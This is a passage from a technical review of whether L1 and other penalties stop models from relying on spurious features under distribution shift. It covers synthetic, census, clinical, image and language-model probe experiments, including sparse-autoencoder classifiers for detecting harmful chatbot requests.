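Ridge and EYE quickly become less effective as the correlation rises, as Hong and colleagues conclude about regularisation in general, but L1 removes the shortcut completely in the first five rows. In the last row, L1's test error is 0.2395, almost the same as the 0.2396 of the model without a penalty. Ridge does worse than no penalty from a correlation of 0.15 onwards, although Hong and colleagues state in a proposition that ridge never increases the weight on a shortcut. Training error was below 0.0001 for every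 method in every row, so these failures could not have been detected from it.

The numbers fit a simple recipe, which is an inference from the results:

Y = 2C + U and S = 2C + δU,

with S on its original scale. Hong and colleagues describe S as also containing noise. But if it did, least squares would give S a weight of zero once training had converged, and the model without a penalty would have no test error. The recipe predicts correlations about 0.04 above the reported ones, which a small chance correlation between C and U would explain. It also reproduces every ridge and EYE error to within 3%.

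Under this recipe, a model with a weight of s on the shortcut needs a weight of 1 − δs on U to fit perfectly. C is exempt, so the L1 cost is

(1 − δs) + s = 1 + (1 − δ)s.

For any δ below 1, this is lowest at s = 0. At δ = 1 the shortcut equals the outcome, and every split between S and U gives the same value. L1 then does not move the weights away from where the unpenalised fit leaves them, which explains the matching errors in the last row.

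If δ were slightly above 1, L1 would move as much weight as possible onto S. At δ = 1.2, where the correlation is about 0.5, L1's test error would be 4.5, compared with 1.6 for ridge. The experiment therefore stops at the value of δ where L1 would go from outperforming ridge to underperforming it.

The ridge penalty, (1 − δs)² + s², is lowest at s = δ/(1 + δ²), so the weight on the shortcut changes gradually with δ and is positive whenever δ is positive. EYE does worse because it also penalises the weight on C. On the original scale, one unit of S replaces two units of C, so EYE uses the shortcut even when δ is zero.

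The results depend heavily on scale. Standardising S would more than double the penalty for using it, and L1 would then remove it at every δ in the table, including 1. In the earlier set-up with U₁ and U₂, L1 fails even with a standardised shortcut, because one weight on S replaces two. The danger a shortcut poses under L1 therefore depends on how much penalised weight it can replace, and its correlation with an unidentified cause is a poor measure of that danger.

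With ridge regression, correlation is a better predictor of how much a model relies on a spurious feature. The experiments in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* show that, at a fixed λ, this reliance increases when the correlation is stronger or the feature is easier to learn.

### Images, text and hospital stays

Hong and colleagues then planted spurious features in three real datasets. They varied the penalty strength and repeated each experiment ten times. The first dataset was Colored-MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in red or green. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour always indicated the correct class in training and the wrong class at test.

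One experiment used a classifier with three groups of features. The known causes came from a network trained to recognise the class, the shortcuts from a network trained to recognise the colour, and the unidentified causes from ResNet-50, an existing image model. With a suitable penalty, the classifier stopped relying on colour. Raising the penalty strength from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so the classifier went from misranking almost all such pairs to ranking almost all of them correctly.

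This was an unusually favourable test. To obtain the known causes, Hong and colleagues trained a network on a second version of the dataset, in which colour was random. Its features already separated the digits without relying on colour. Anyone with such a dataset could train the classifier on it directly. The design resembles the first synthetic set-up, where the clean, unpenalised features are enough to predict the label.

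The second dataset, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task was to tell whether the first implies or contradicts the second. People who write contradictions tend to use words such as "not". Hong and colleagues strengthened this pattern so that every contradiction in the training set contained a negation word, and in the test set they put negation words in the implication pairs instead. Regularisation strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also hurt predictions. They attribute this to a partial correlation between the shortcuts and the unidentified causes, which here came from the language model BERT.

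They describe penalties from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ as effective in one set of results, without naming the dataset, and take this as a sign of robustness. That range cannot apply to the improvement on Colored-MNIST, where a penalty of 10⁻³ was still far too weak. Cross-validation on the colour-matched training images could not find a suitable strength either, because colour predicts the class perfectly in those images.

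The third task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, using MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Hong and colleagues selected nineteen variables and treated the twelve whose correlation with length of stay exceeded 0.1 as known causes. They then used the length of stay to create ten shortcut features that correlated strongly with it in the training data but were random in the test data. These shortcuts were difficult to remove with the penalties.

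The rule for choosing known causes is weak, because the planted shortcuts would also have passed it. The shortcuts also behave like effects of the outcome, and the other variables presumably leave much of the outcome unexplained, unlike in the synthetic data. Suppose the known variables explain 20% of the variation in length of stay, and a standardised shortcut has a correlation of 0.95 with length of stay. If the shortcut is related to the known variables only through length of stay, its covariance with the unexplained part is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and L1 removes it only when λ reaches 0.76. The seven remaining variables have correlations of at most 0.1 with length of stay, so L1 would normally remove them at a much smaller λ. A penalty strong enough to remove the shortcuts would then leave only the twelve variables the analyst had already chosen.

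### Hundreds of spurious features

The synthetic experiments by Hong and colleagues have a single shortcut and no noise in the outcome. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, simulated a harder problem with 500 features and 360 observations from three environments. Of the features, 100 are invariant, 100 mix invariant and environmental influences, and 300 are spurious. The outcome depends on the first two groups plus noise. The test data come from a fourth environment. The table shows the mean squared errors, averaged over 50 runs.

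| Penalty | Training | New data, same environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 29.3 | 63.9 |
| L1 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| Ridge | 0.10 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| L1 and ridge | 0.17 | 3.2 | 11.8 |

All three penalties greatly reduce the error in the new environment. Most of this gain probably comes from less overfitting, because with more features than observations, the model without a penalty fits the noise almost perfectly. L1 reduces the error by 89% on new data from the same environments and by 80% in the new one, so ordinary cross-validation would have detected the benefit. In Colored-MNIST, by contrast, a better score on the training distribution means more reliance on colour.

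The differences between the penalties are too small to rank them. The standard errors in the new environment are about 4 to 5, while the averages for L1 and ridge differ by only 0.8.

Wen and colleagues also counted the zero weights and found that L1 removed 68% of the spurious features but 49% of the invariant ones. L1 therefore selected features better than chance, but the final model still had about 97 spurious features and only 51 invariant ones. With a ridge penalty added, the model kept more of both, about 132 spurious and 65 invariant, and its average error was slightly lower. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a pair of correlated features, the combined penalty keeps both whenever L1 alone does, and sometimes when L1 alone drops one. This helps if both features are invariant, but the proof also covers pairs that include a spurious one.

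Neither Wen and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues varied the number of spurious features while holding their strength fixed. In the exact solution for uncorrelated features, this number strongly affects how much the LASSO improves on least squares. A direct test would vary the number and the strength separately, and report the error at both the λ chosen by cross-validation and the best λ.

### A handful of planted examples

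In an earlier experiment, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022, *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*) tested how many training examples need to contain a spurious feature before a model learns it. They added a fixed pattern to a few images from one class in three standard image datasets, each with at least 50,000 training images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than a tenth.

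For a pattern of random pixels spread over the whole image, three examples were enough to increase this count significantly in all six plotted combinations of dataset and class. In some cases a single example had a clear effect. Patterns spread over many pixels generally had more influence than small ones in a corner. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when every test image contained the pattern.

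Yang and colleagues tested three remedies but did not test L1. A ridge penalty and random noise added to the training images both reduced reliance on the pattern. Gradient clipping, which limits how much each example can change the weights in one step, did not reduce it.

A linear model suggests why ridge helps. In this model, the pattern is a single feature that equals one in 3 of 60,000 images and zero in the rest, and is uncorrelated with the other features. If a tenth of all images belong to the target class, the least-squares weight on the pattern is 0.9. The feature's variance is only 0.00005, so without standardisation a ridge penalty of λ = 0.001 cuts the weight to 0.04. The feature's covariance with the outcome is 0.000045, so an L1 penalty of the same strength would set the weight to zero.

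Both penalties would do the same to a rare causal feature, as with the drug dose that barely varied in training. Standardising the features would also remove much of the protection, because the covariance would rise to 0.006 and L1 would remove the pattern only at a λ above 0.006.

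## Tests on real population data

When a model trained on one real population is applied to another, many things change at once. The true causal weights are also unknown, so the excess OOD error is unknown too. Researchers can still compare how accurately different models predict in the new population and check whether sparser models lose less accuracy there.

### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues ran such a test with an L1 penalty. They used 2024 data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on California and tested on Texas, keeping only people in the thirty occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They got the data through Folktables, a software package that defines several prediction tasks on the survey, and the models could use 29 features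 from five of these tasks. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column produced 711 columns, only 287 of which belong to the features that Folktables uses for predicting income.

They used logistic regression because the outcome is yes or no. It turns the weighted sum of the features into a probability and replaces the squared error with a loss suited to probabilities. The L1 penalty works much as before. They tried 17 penalty strengths and fitted the model five times at each, each time holding out a different random fifth of the Californians for validation.

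The table gives the average results at seven of these strengths, with λ converted to a penalty on the mean loss. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people above and below the threshold.

| λ | Columns in the model | California (validation) | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.0099 | 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 0.0029 | 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 0.00054 | 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
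| 0.00015 | 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 0.00003 | 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 0.00000015 | 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at 102 columns. Choosing λ by validation accuracy in California gives 449 columns and lowers accuracy in Texas by 0.6 percentage points. The loss is small, and some loss is unsurprising because validation data from the training population cannot detect a shift. On the Californian validation data, the two models differ by only 0.2 points, about as much as the result varies between random splits. Choosing the sparsest model within 0.2 points of the best would have avoided the loss by selecting 102 columns, without using any Texan incomes.

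Reducing the number of columns below about a hundred did not make the models more robust. Every model with between 8 and 164 columns was 0.7 to 0.9 points less accurate in Texas than in California, so adding columns in this range helped about equally in both states. The gap widened to 1.5 points at 449 columns and 10.3 points at 702.

### Sparsity, shrinkage or location

Relaxing an L1 penalty lets more columns into the model and enlarges the weights already there. Most of the fall in Texas happens between λ = 0.00003 and the weakest penalty, where the model gains only 30 columns but loses 5.6 points. Aaronson and colleagues did not try a ridge penalty, so their results can't separate the benefit of removing columns from the benefit of keeping weights small.

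The way they encoded the data may also explain part of the fall. They made columns only for categories found in California, which dropped any category found only in Texas and gave every Texan a zero in the columns for categories found only in California. The five Folktables tasks include a person's state and codes for where they live and work. If the state has its own column, its value is one for every Californian and zero for every Texan.

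In the training data, such a column is an exact copy of the model's constant term. The software they used penalises the constant term like any other weight, so the L1 penalty does not determine how the total weight is split between the two, as with any pair of identical features. In Texas the column's share disappears, which shifts every Texan's score by the same amount. Area codes can cause a similar problem, because a Californian code either doesn't occur in Texas or belongs to a different place. Accuracy would then fall even if education, age and working hours predicted income equally well in both states. An analyst could identify these columns by name and remove them, and a rerun without them would show how much of the fall they caused.

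Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of each column differs between the states. The largest difference among the columns in the model rises when the model has around 100 of them, close to where accuracy in Texas starts to fall. But the largest difference tends to rise anyway as columns are added. They claim only an association between sparsity and out-of-distribution accuracy, which is as much as the experiment supports. The experiment covers one pair of states, and all five repetitions use the same Texans, so the small variation between repetitions can't be used to estimate how much the result would vary between states.

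### Causal features against all features

Removing features because they are not causal had a different outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that use all available features with models restricted to causal ones on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, mostly from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. In each task, models are trained on some groups of people or institutions and tested on others, as in these five examples.

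| Task | Test group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | Racial groups other than white | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by hand, after consulting published research, government sources and a doctor. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. For income, that left age, sex, race and place of birth. Education did not qualify because income can also affect it, since people need money to pay for college. Nastl and Hardt instead put education in a wider set of "arguably causal" features, along with occupation and working hours.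 This set also includes features that the outcome may affect, and features whose own effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain.

For each set of features, they trained up to 23 kinds of model, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to find invariant relations. They tuned each on data from the training groups. In all 16 tasks, the models that used all features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used the strictly causal features came last.

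The advantage of using all features varies a great deal between tasks. For income, the plotted out-of-domain accuracies range from roughly 60% to 80%. For deaths in hospital they span about two percentage points, and for diabetes and unemployment about one, so the advantage in those tasks can be no larger than that. The strictly causal models were often very weak, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common answer.

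Using only the causal features mostly did not reduce the loss of accuracy after the shift. The loss was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. The causal features did better only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model always predicted the majority outcome. The arguably causal features make a fairer comparison because they include more of the real causes. The loss with them was indistinguishable from the loss with all features in 15 of the 16 tasks.

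In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt considered some features to be effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure when the outcome was diabetes. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant on the training groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the test group. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

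None of this tests the LASSO, which has no information about causes. Nastl and Hardt came closest to testing sparsity itself when they drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. In 13 tasks, no subset significantly beat the full set. In the remaining task, predicting whether a pupil answers an online exercise correctly, some subsets did better, all of which lacked the feature that records the skill being tested. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. The skill also clearly affects whether the answer is right, so the subsets that did better were missing a cause of the outcome.

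### Replies and explanations

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, a 2025 reply to Nastl and Hardt, points out that several of their "causal" features have a relation to the outcome that changes between domains, while some non-causal features have a stable one. It argues that Nastl and Hardt should have checked stability before selecting the features, and that their results show that the assumptions of causal generalisation fail on these datasets. Nastl and Hardt conclude much the same, writing that their findings don't contradict the theory, whose assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Under the definition used here, a feature is causal only if its relation to the outcome survives the shift, so some of their causal features would not qualify.

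Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why methods based on invariant features often perform worse than ordinary training. Data from the training populations may not be enough to identify which features are invariant. Even when they are, a model restricted to those features may predict poorly on the population of interest. For example, the causes of skin cancer form an invariant set for predicting the disease in a new population. Adding a symptom that looks the same in the training and new populations gives another invariant set and a more accurate model.

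A few labelled cases from the new population can be enough to choose which set to use. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate sets, divided by the difference in test error between the best candidate and the others. This assumes plenty of training data and a limited shift in the features. For ordinary cross-validation on the new cases, the number needed may grow with the inverse square of that difference, so halving the difference would quadruple it. Causal knowledge helps most under large shifts, which also tend to produce large differences in test error.

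The earlier example with a cause x, an outcome y = x + ε and an effect s = y + η shows how large a shift has to be. The causal model has a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. Least squares has an error of ½ while the link between s and y is intact, and 2 once it is broken. If the link breaks in a share q of the test cases, the average error is

½(1 − q) + 2q,

which exceeds 1 only when q is above one third. Up to that point, the model with the non-causal feature predicts better, although it also loses more accuracy than the causal model does.

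In simulations with linear and neural-network relations, Nastl and Hardt likewise found that using all features gave the best accuracy under most shifts. The causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong and confined to variables caused by the outcome.

The results of the census experiment and the 16 tasks are therefore compatible. The LASSO removes weak predictors first, whether they are causal or not. By the time it had reduced the 711 columns to 102, it had probably discarded many area codes that are uninformative in Texas, and it had lost 0.2 points in California. Restricting a model to features that are certain to be causes removes strong predictors too. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time from the income task, accuracy fell significantly without marital status or without insurance through an employer. Both features indicate a person's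 economic position in New England as well as elsewhere.

The Californian data include an even stronger non-causal predictor, the ratio of a family's income to the poverty line, which one of the Folktables tasks uses. The ratio depends partly on the person's own income, so it is an effect of the outcome, and the L1 penalty would very probably keep it. Keeping it is the right choice for predicting incomes in Texas, because the Census Bureau calculates the ratio the same way in both states.

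### What removing a spurious feature can cost

A spurious feature can improve accuracy even if it adds no information beyond the causal features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this for linear models with more features than observations. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly in such models. Khani and Liang study the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the limit of ridge regression as λ falls to zero.

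Suppose the outcome is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + az₂, with no noise. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s is 1 and the outcome is 2. Without the spurious feature, the fit gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of zero, because z₂ never varied. With the spurious feature, the fit gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Since s contains a units of z₂, the second model effectively gives z₂ a weight of a, which is closer than zero to the true weight of 2 when a is between 0 and 4. Adding the spurious feature therefore changes the model in a direction that the training data did not cover, which can make its predictions better or worse.

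In this example, an L1 penalty does not determine how the weight is split between z₁ and s, because every non-negative split of a total weight of 2 has the same L1 norm. If s were slightly larger than z₁ in the training example, L1 would put all the weight on s. The implied weight on z₂ would then be about 2a, which is better than a weight of zero only if a is between 0 and 2.

Khani and Liang prove that the relation between a spurious feature and the outcome is never enough to guarantee that removing the feature helps. This holds even if the two are independent in both training and test data, because the effect of removal also depends on which directions the other features cover. They also show that removing one spurious feature can increase the weight on another, from ⅔ to 1 in an example with two spurious features. A LASSO that removes some spurious features may therefore rely more on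 those it keeps.

All of this assumes that s keeps its relation to the other features at test time. If s can instead take any value within its possible range, the model that uses s always has the larger worst-case error.

Their experiments show both sides of this trade-off. In one, a small neural network had to recognise a handwritten digit next to a second digit, which matched the first in 90% of pairs. With 1,000 labelled examples, removing the second digit lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs but rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs. If accuracy on each type of pair stays fixed, removing the second digit gives higher overall accuracy once more than about 14% of pairs are mismatched. With randomly paired digits, 90% would be mismatched, and overall accuracy would be about 67% without the second digit and 58%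 with it.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect lipstick and the spurious feature was wearing earrings. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both lipstick and earrings, and rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings only.

More training data reduced the accuracy lost by removing the spurious feature, because the data left fewer directions uncovered. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 new examples, then trained a second model on those labels without the feature. On the photographs, the second model reached 83.2% accuracy without using the earrings, close to the original model's 83.5%.

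### Clinical models in new databases

*Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data* (Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues, 2024) is a large, direct comparison of L1 and ridge penalties after a change of population. It used five American databases of insurance claims and health records, all broader than a single hospital. The patients studied were all taking medication for depression, but the populations differed considerably, with mean age ranging from 34 in the Medicaid database to 75 in the Medicare one.

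They used the previous year's diagnoses, drugs and procedures to predict 21 outcomes, such as stroke, fracture and insomnia, over the following year. For each outcome in each of five databases, they fitted logistic regressions with seven kinds of penalty, one of them tuned in two ways, for a total of 840 models. They tuned each model's penalty using only its training database, then tested the model on the other four.

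| Penalty | Rank by AUC, same database | Rank by AUC, new databases | Typical number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | Joint first | Joint first | 189 |
| Elastic net | Joint first | Joint first | 245 |
| Ridge | Third | Third | 4,013 |
| Approximate subset selection | Last | Last | 13 to 17 |

The adaptive LASSO and adaptive elastic net ranked between ridge and subset selection. Fridgeirsson and colleagues suggest that the adaptive methods' starting weights, which came from ridge regression, may have been too biased to set the penalties well.

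The LASSO beat ridge in both the original and the new databases. The methods ranked in the same order in both settings, and the average AUC gap between the best and the worst was 2.8 percentage points in each. The models with 13 to 17 features stayed at the bottom of the ranking in new databases, which suggests that using few features did not protect them against these shifts. As in the census data, models of intermediate size performed best, but here choosing the type of penalty by its accuracy in the original database would have given the right choice for the new ones.

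The sparsest models had one advantage in the original databases, where their predicted risks matched the observed rates most closely. No method clearly led on this measure in new databases, and the differences were tiny in both settings.

These shifts changed the patient population but probably left most links between diagnoses and outcomes in place. Nastl and Hardt describe a medical case where such a link would no longer hold. In data from 78 hospitals, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records would recommend treating them at home, without the care that had kept them alive. A stronger L1 penalty would remove asthma from the model only if asthma predicted survival weakly.

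In one study of hospital records, combining features worked better than choosing among them. Researchers trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into one feature. The LASSO tends to keep only one of several near-identical recordings, so its predictions get worse if the new system no longer uses that one.

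## Sparse penalties on learned features and in neural networks

A neural network learns its own features, whereas hospital experts can group measurements by hand. A typical image classifier turns pixels into 2,048 numbers, and its last layer is a linear model of those numbers. An L1 penalty on the last layer's weights is therefore a LASSO on learned features, with a classification loss instead of squared error.

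Researchers call neural networks "sparse" in three senses. Feature sparsity means that the last layer gives most of the learned features a weight of zero. Connection sparsity means that most weights throughout the network are zero, usually because of pruning, although the last layer may still use every learned feature. Activation sparsity means that each input makes only a few features non-zero. Different inputs can activate different features, so the last layer may still depend on all of them. Only feature sparsity corresponds to what the LASSO does in a linear model.

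Feature sparsity protects less against spurious features when the features are learned than when they are ordinary input columns, because each learned feature can depend on every pixel, including the background. If a last layer sets the weights on 2,000 of its 2,048 learned features to zero, the remaining 48 can still carry information from the whole image.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied an L1 penalty to the last layer of networks that had learned spurious features. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which all but 240 of the 4,795 training images show the bird on its usual background. They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of bird type and background.

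A standard network reached 73.8% accuracy in its worst group. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised the same network's accuracy to 93.7%, and raised that of a network trained without mismatched backgrounds from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the learned features fixed and replaced only the last layer. They took a small set of held-out images, dropped images at random until all groups were the same size, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the standardised features. They also fitted the regression without the penalty on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature.

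| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Retrained on balanced data, no L1 penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Retrained on balanced data, L1 penalty | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the balanced data. The penalty adds 5 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA, probably by removing chance correlations. Once the groups are balanced, the background no longer predicts the type of bird, but only about 500 images are left to fit 2,048 features. With that many unrelated features, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.16. The comparison is with no penalty, so ridge might have helped as much.

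Using an L1 penalty to reduce reliance on the background would be much harder with the original training images, because background and bird type agree in 95% of them. The balanced data also solve the problem of choosing λ. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned it for worst-group accuracy on held-out images with known groups, where relying on the background raises the error.

Their final classifier is less sparse than a single LASSO fit because it averages the weights from ten fits to different balanced subsets. A feature gets a non-zero weight if any of the ten fits selects it, unless its weights cancel exactly. On CelebA, averaging helped at least as much as the penalty did. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85% with one fit to 88.6% with an average of three.

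Retraining lowers accuracy on the training distribution. With the groups weighted by their share of the training data, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Khani and Liang found a similar trade-off when they removed earrings as a feature from a lipstick detector.

The method also depends on the network having learned the causal features. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network without first training it on ImageNet, a large photo collection, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 53.9%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, the method can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

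When learned features mix several signals, shrinkage can even reintroduce a spurious one. Suppose one feature is the sum of a bird signal and a background signal, another is the background signal alone, and the two signals are independent with variance one. If the outcome equals the bird signal, least squares subtracts the second feature from the first, and the background cancels. With standardised features and λ = 0.1, the LASSO shrinks both weights, and the cancellation is no longer exact. The resulting model has a weight of 0.76 on the bird signal and 0.10 on the background signal. Removing the second feature would make this worse. As with indoor and outdoor temperature, whether a sparse rule works well depends on the coordinates.

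### Sparse classifiers on language-model features

Individual units in a language model also tend to mix concepts. Researchers try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each list of activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a much larger dictionary. Many latents correspond to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder has activation sparsity. A classifier that uses only a few of its latents also has feature sparsity, and several groups hoped it would ignore spurious concepts.

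*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder latents from the language model Gemma-2-9B. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, it selected the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty. The main alternative was a dense probe, a logistic regression with a ridge penalty on the model's original activations.

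For eight tasks they also made shifted test sets of 300 examples each. Three changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used existing, more extreme versions of the task. The dense probes generally did better on the shifted data. Without a shift, the sparse probes beat the dense ones on only 2.2% of the datasets.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text, with French translations as the out-of-distribution test. The table shows the AUC of four individual latents, with descriptions written by another language model.

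| What the latent responds to | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms and parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor places and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

A model that uses only the first latent is as sparse as possible, easy to interpret and nearly perfect in English, but it fails in French because the latent does not respond to the French phrase. Under the practical definition used here, the latent is spurious for this shift, even though its description matches the task. An L1 penalty would select it because it is the strongest predictor in training.

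Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents based on their meaning. They gave OpenAI's o1 model descriptions of eight latents, told it about the coming shift, and had it rank the latents by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment, but it failed on a third task, recognising politicians. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", o1 ranked the laboratory latent last, although that latent had the highest AUC on the French text.

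Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on a single task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, which are text added to get the chatbot to comply. The shifted test set came from different sources and contained jailbreaks absent from training. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for words in a dangerous request.

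The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the shifted data. Classifiers with around twenty latents were also nearly perfect on the training distribution, but clearly worse on the shifted data. Smith and colleagues selected latents either by the difference between class averages or with an L1 penalty followed by an unpenalised refit, with similar results. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

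Part of the gap comes from the autoencoder rather than from selecting few features. Smith and colleagues fitted dense probes to the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on the training distribution, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the shifted data. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly after the shift. The experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues also mix several effects, because the features, the preselection and the penalty all differ between the two kinds of probe. Comparing an L1 probe with a ridge probe on the same latents would better isolate the effect of the penalty.

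Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts needed. The dictionary may also represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, in which case sparsity would not favour the real ones.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the results are weak evidence about autoencoders, because even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is also what people hope for from the LASSO. Marks considers having a person approve or reject individual latents a fairer use of interpretability. That person supplies knowledge of which concepts are spurious, which a penalty on the number of latents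 cannot do.

Latents help people find spurious features. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for recognising harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before running the comparison, which helped the dense probe too. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They could also find this flaw by checking which words most activated a dense probe.

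The evidence from image models is more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on autoencoder features were more accurate out of distribution than those trained on the original features. But the autoencoders were trained on ImageNet before the classifiers were fitted, which the paper suggests may have made the classes easier to predict. The improvement may therefore come from extra training on relevant images.

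*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies a shift in which familiar concepts appear in new combinations, and finds that dense probes can also fail. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are present at a time. Suppose three concepts are represented along different lines in a plane. For a linear probe for the first concept to be unaffected by the other two, it would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions, and no non-zero vector in the plane is. The probe may therefore work on the combinations in the training data but fail on a new one.

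In the paper's toy example, the training data pairs concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data pairs 1 with 3. Autoencoders failed to recover the concepts even with full supervision, but sparse coding succeeded. For each input, sparse coding runs a separate search for the few concepts that best reproduce the input's activations. This search can be a LASSO problem, with the activations as the outcome and the concepts' directions as the features. But the LASSO weights describe a single input, and a classifier trained on the weights from many inputs could still rely on a spurious concept.

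*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses autoencoder directions to distinguish familiar inputs from shifted ones and to locate the concepts that a model has replaced with spurious features.

### Pruning connections

Pruning a network's connections might remove the parts that compute spurious features. In 2022, Xiao Zhou and others combined pruning with invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed for data from several environments. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same last layer is best in every environment. In practice, it usually penalises how much each environment's error would still fall if the last layer were adjusted to that environment alone.

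For example, suppose the outcome has variance 1 and a spurious feature equals the outcome plus noise, with a noise variance of 0.25 in one environment and 1 in another. The best weights on this feature are 0.8 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Pooling the data gives a weight of 0.62, which is not the best weight in either environment, so the penalty is positive. The penalty would be zero for a causal feature with a stable relation to the outcome.

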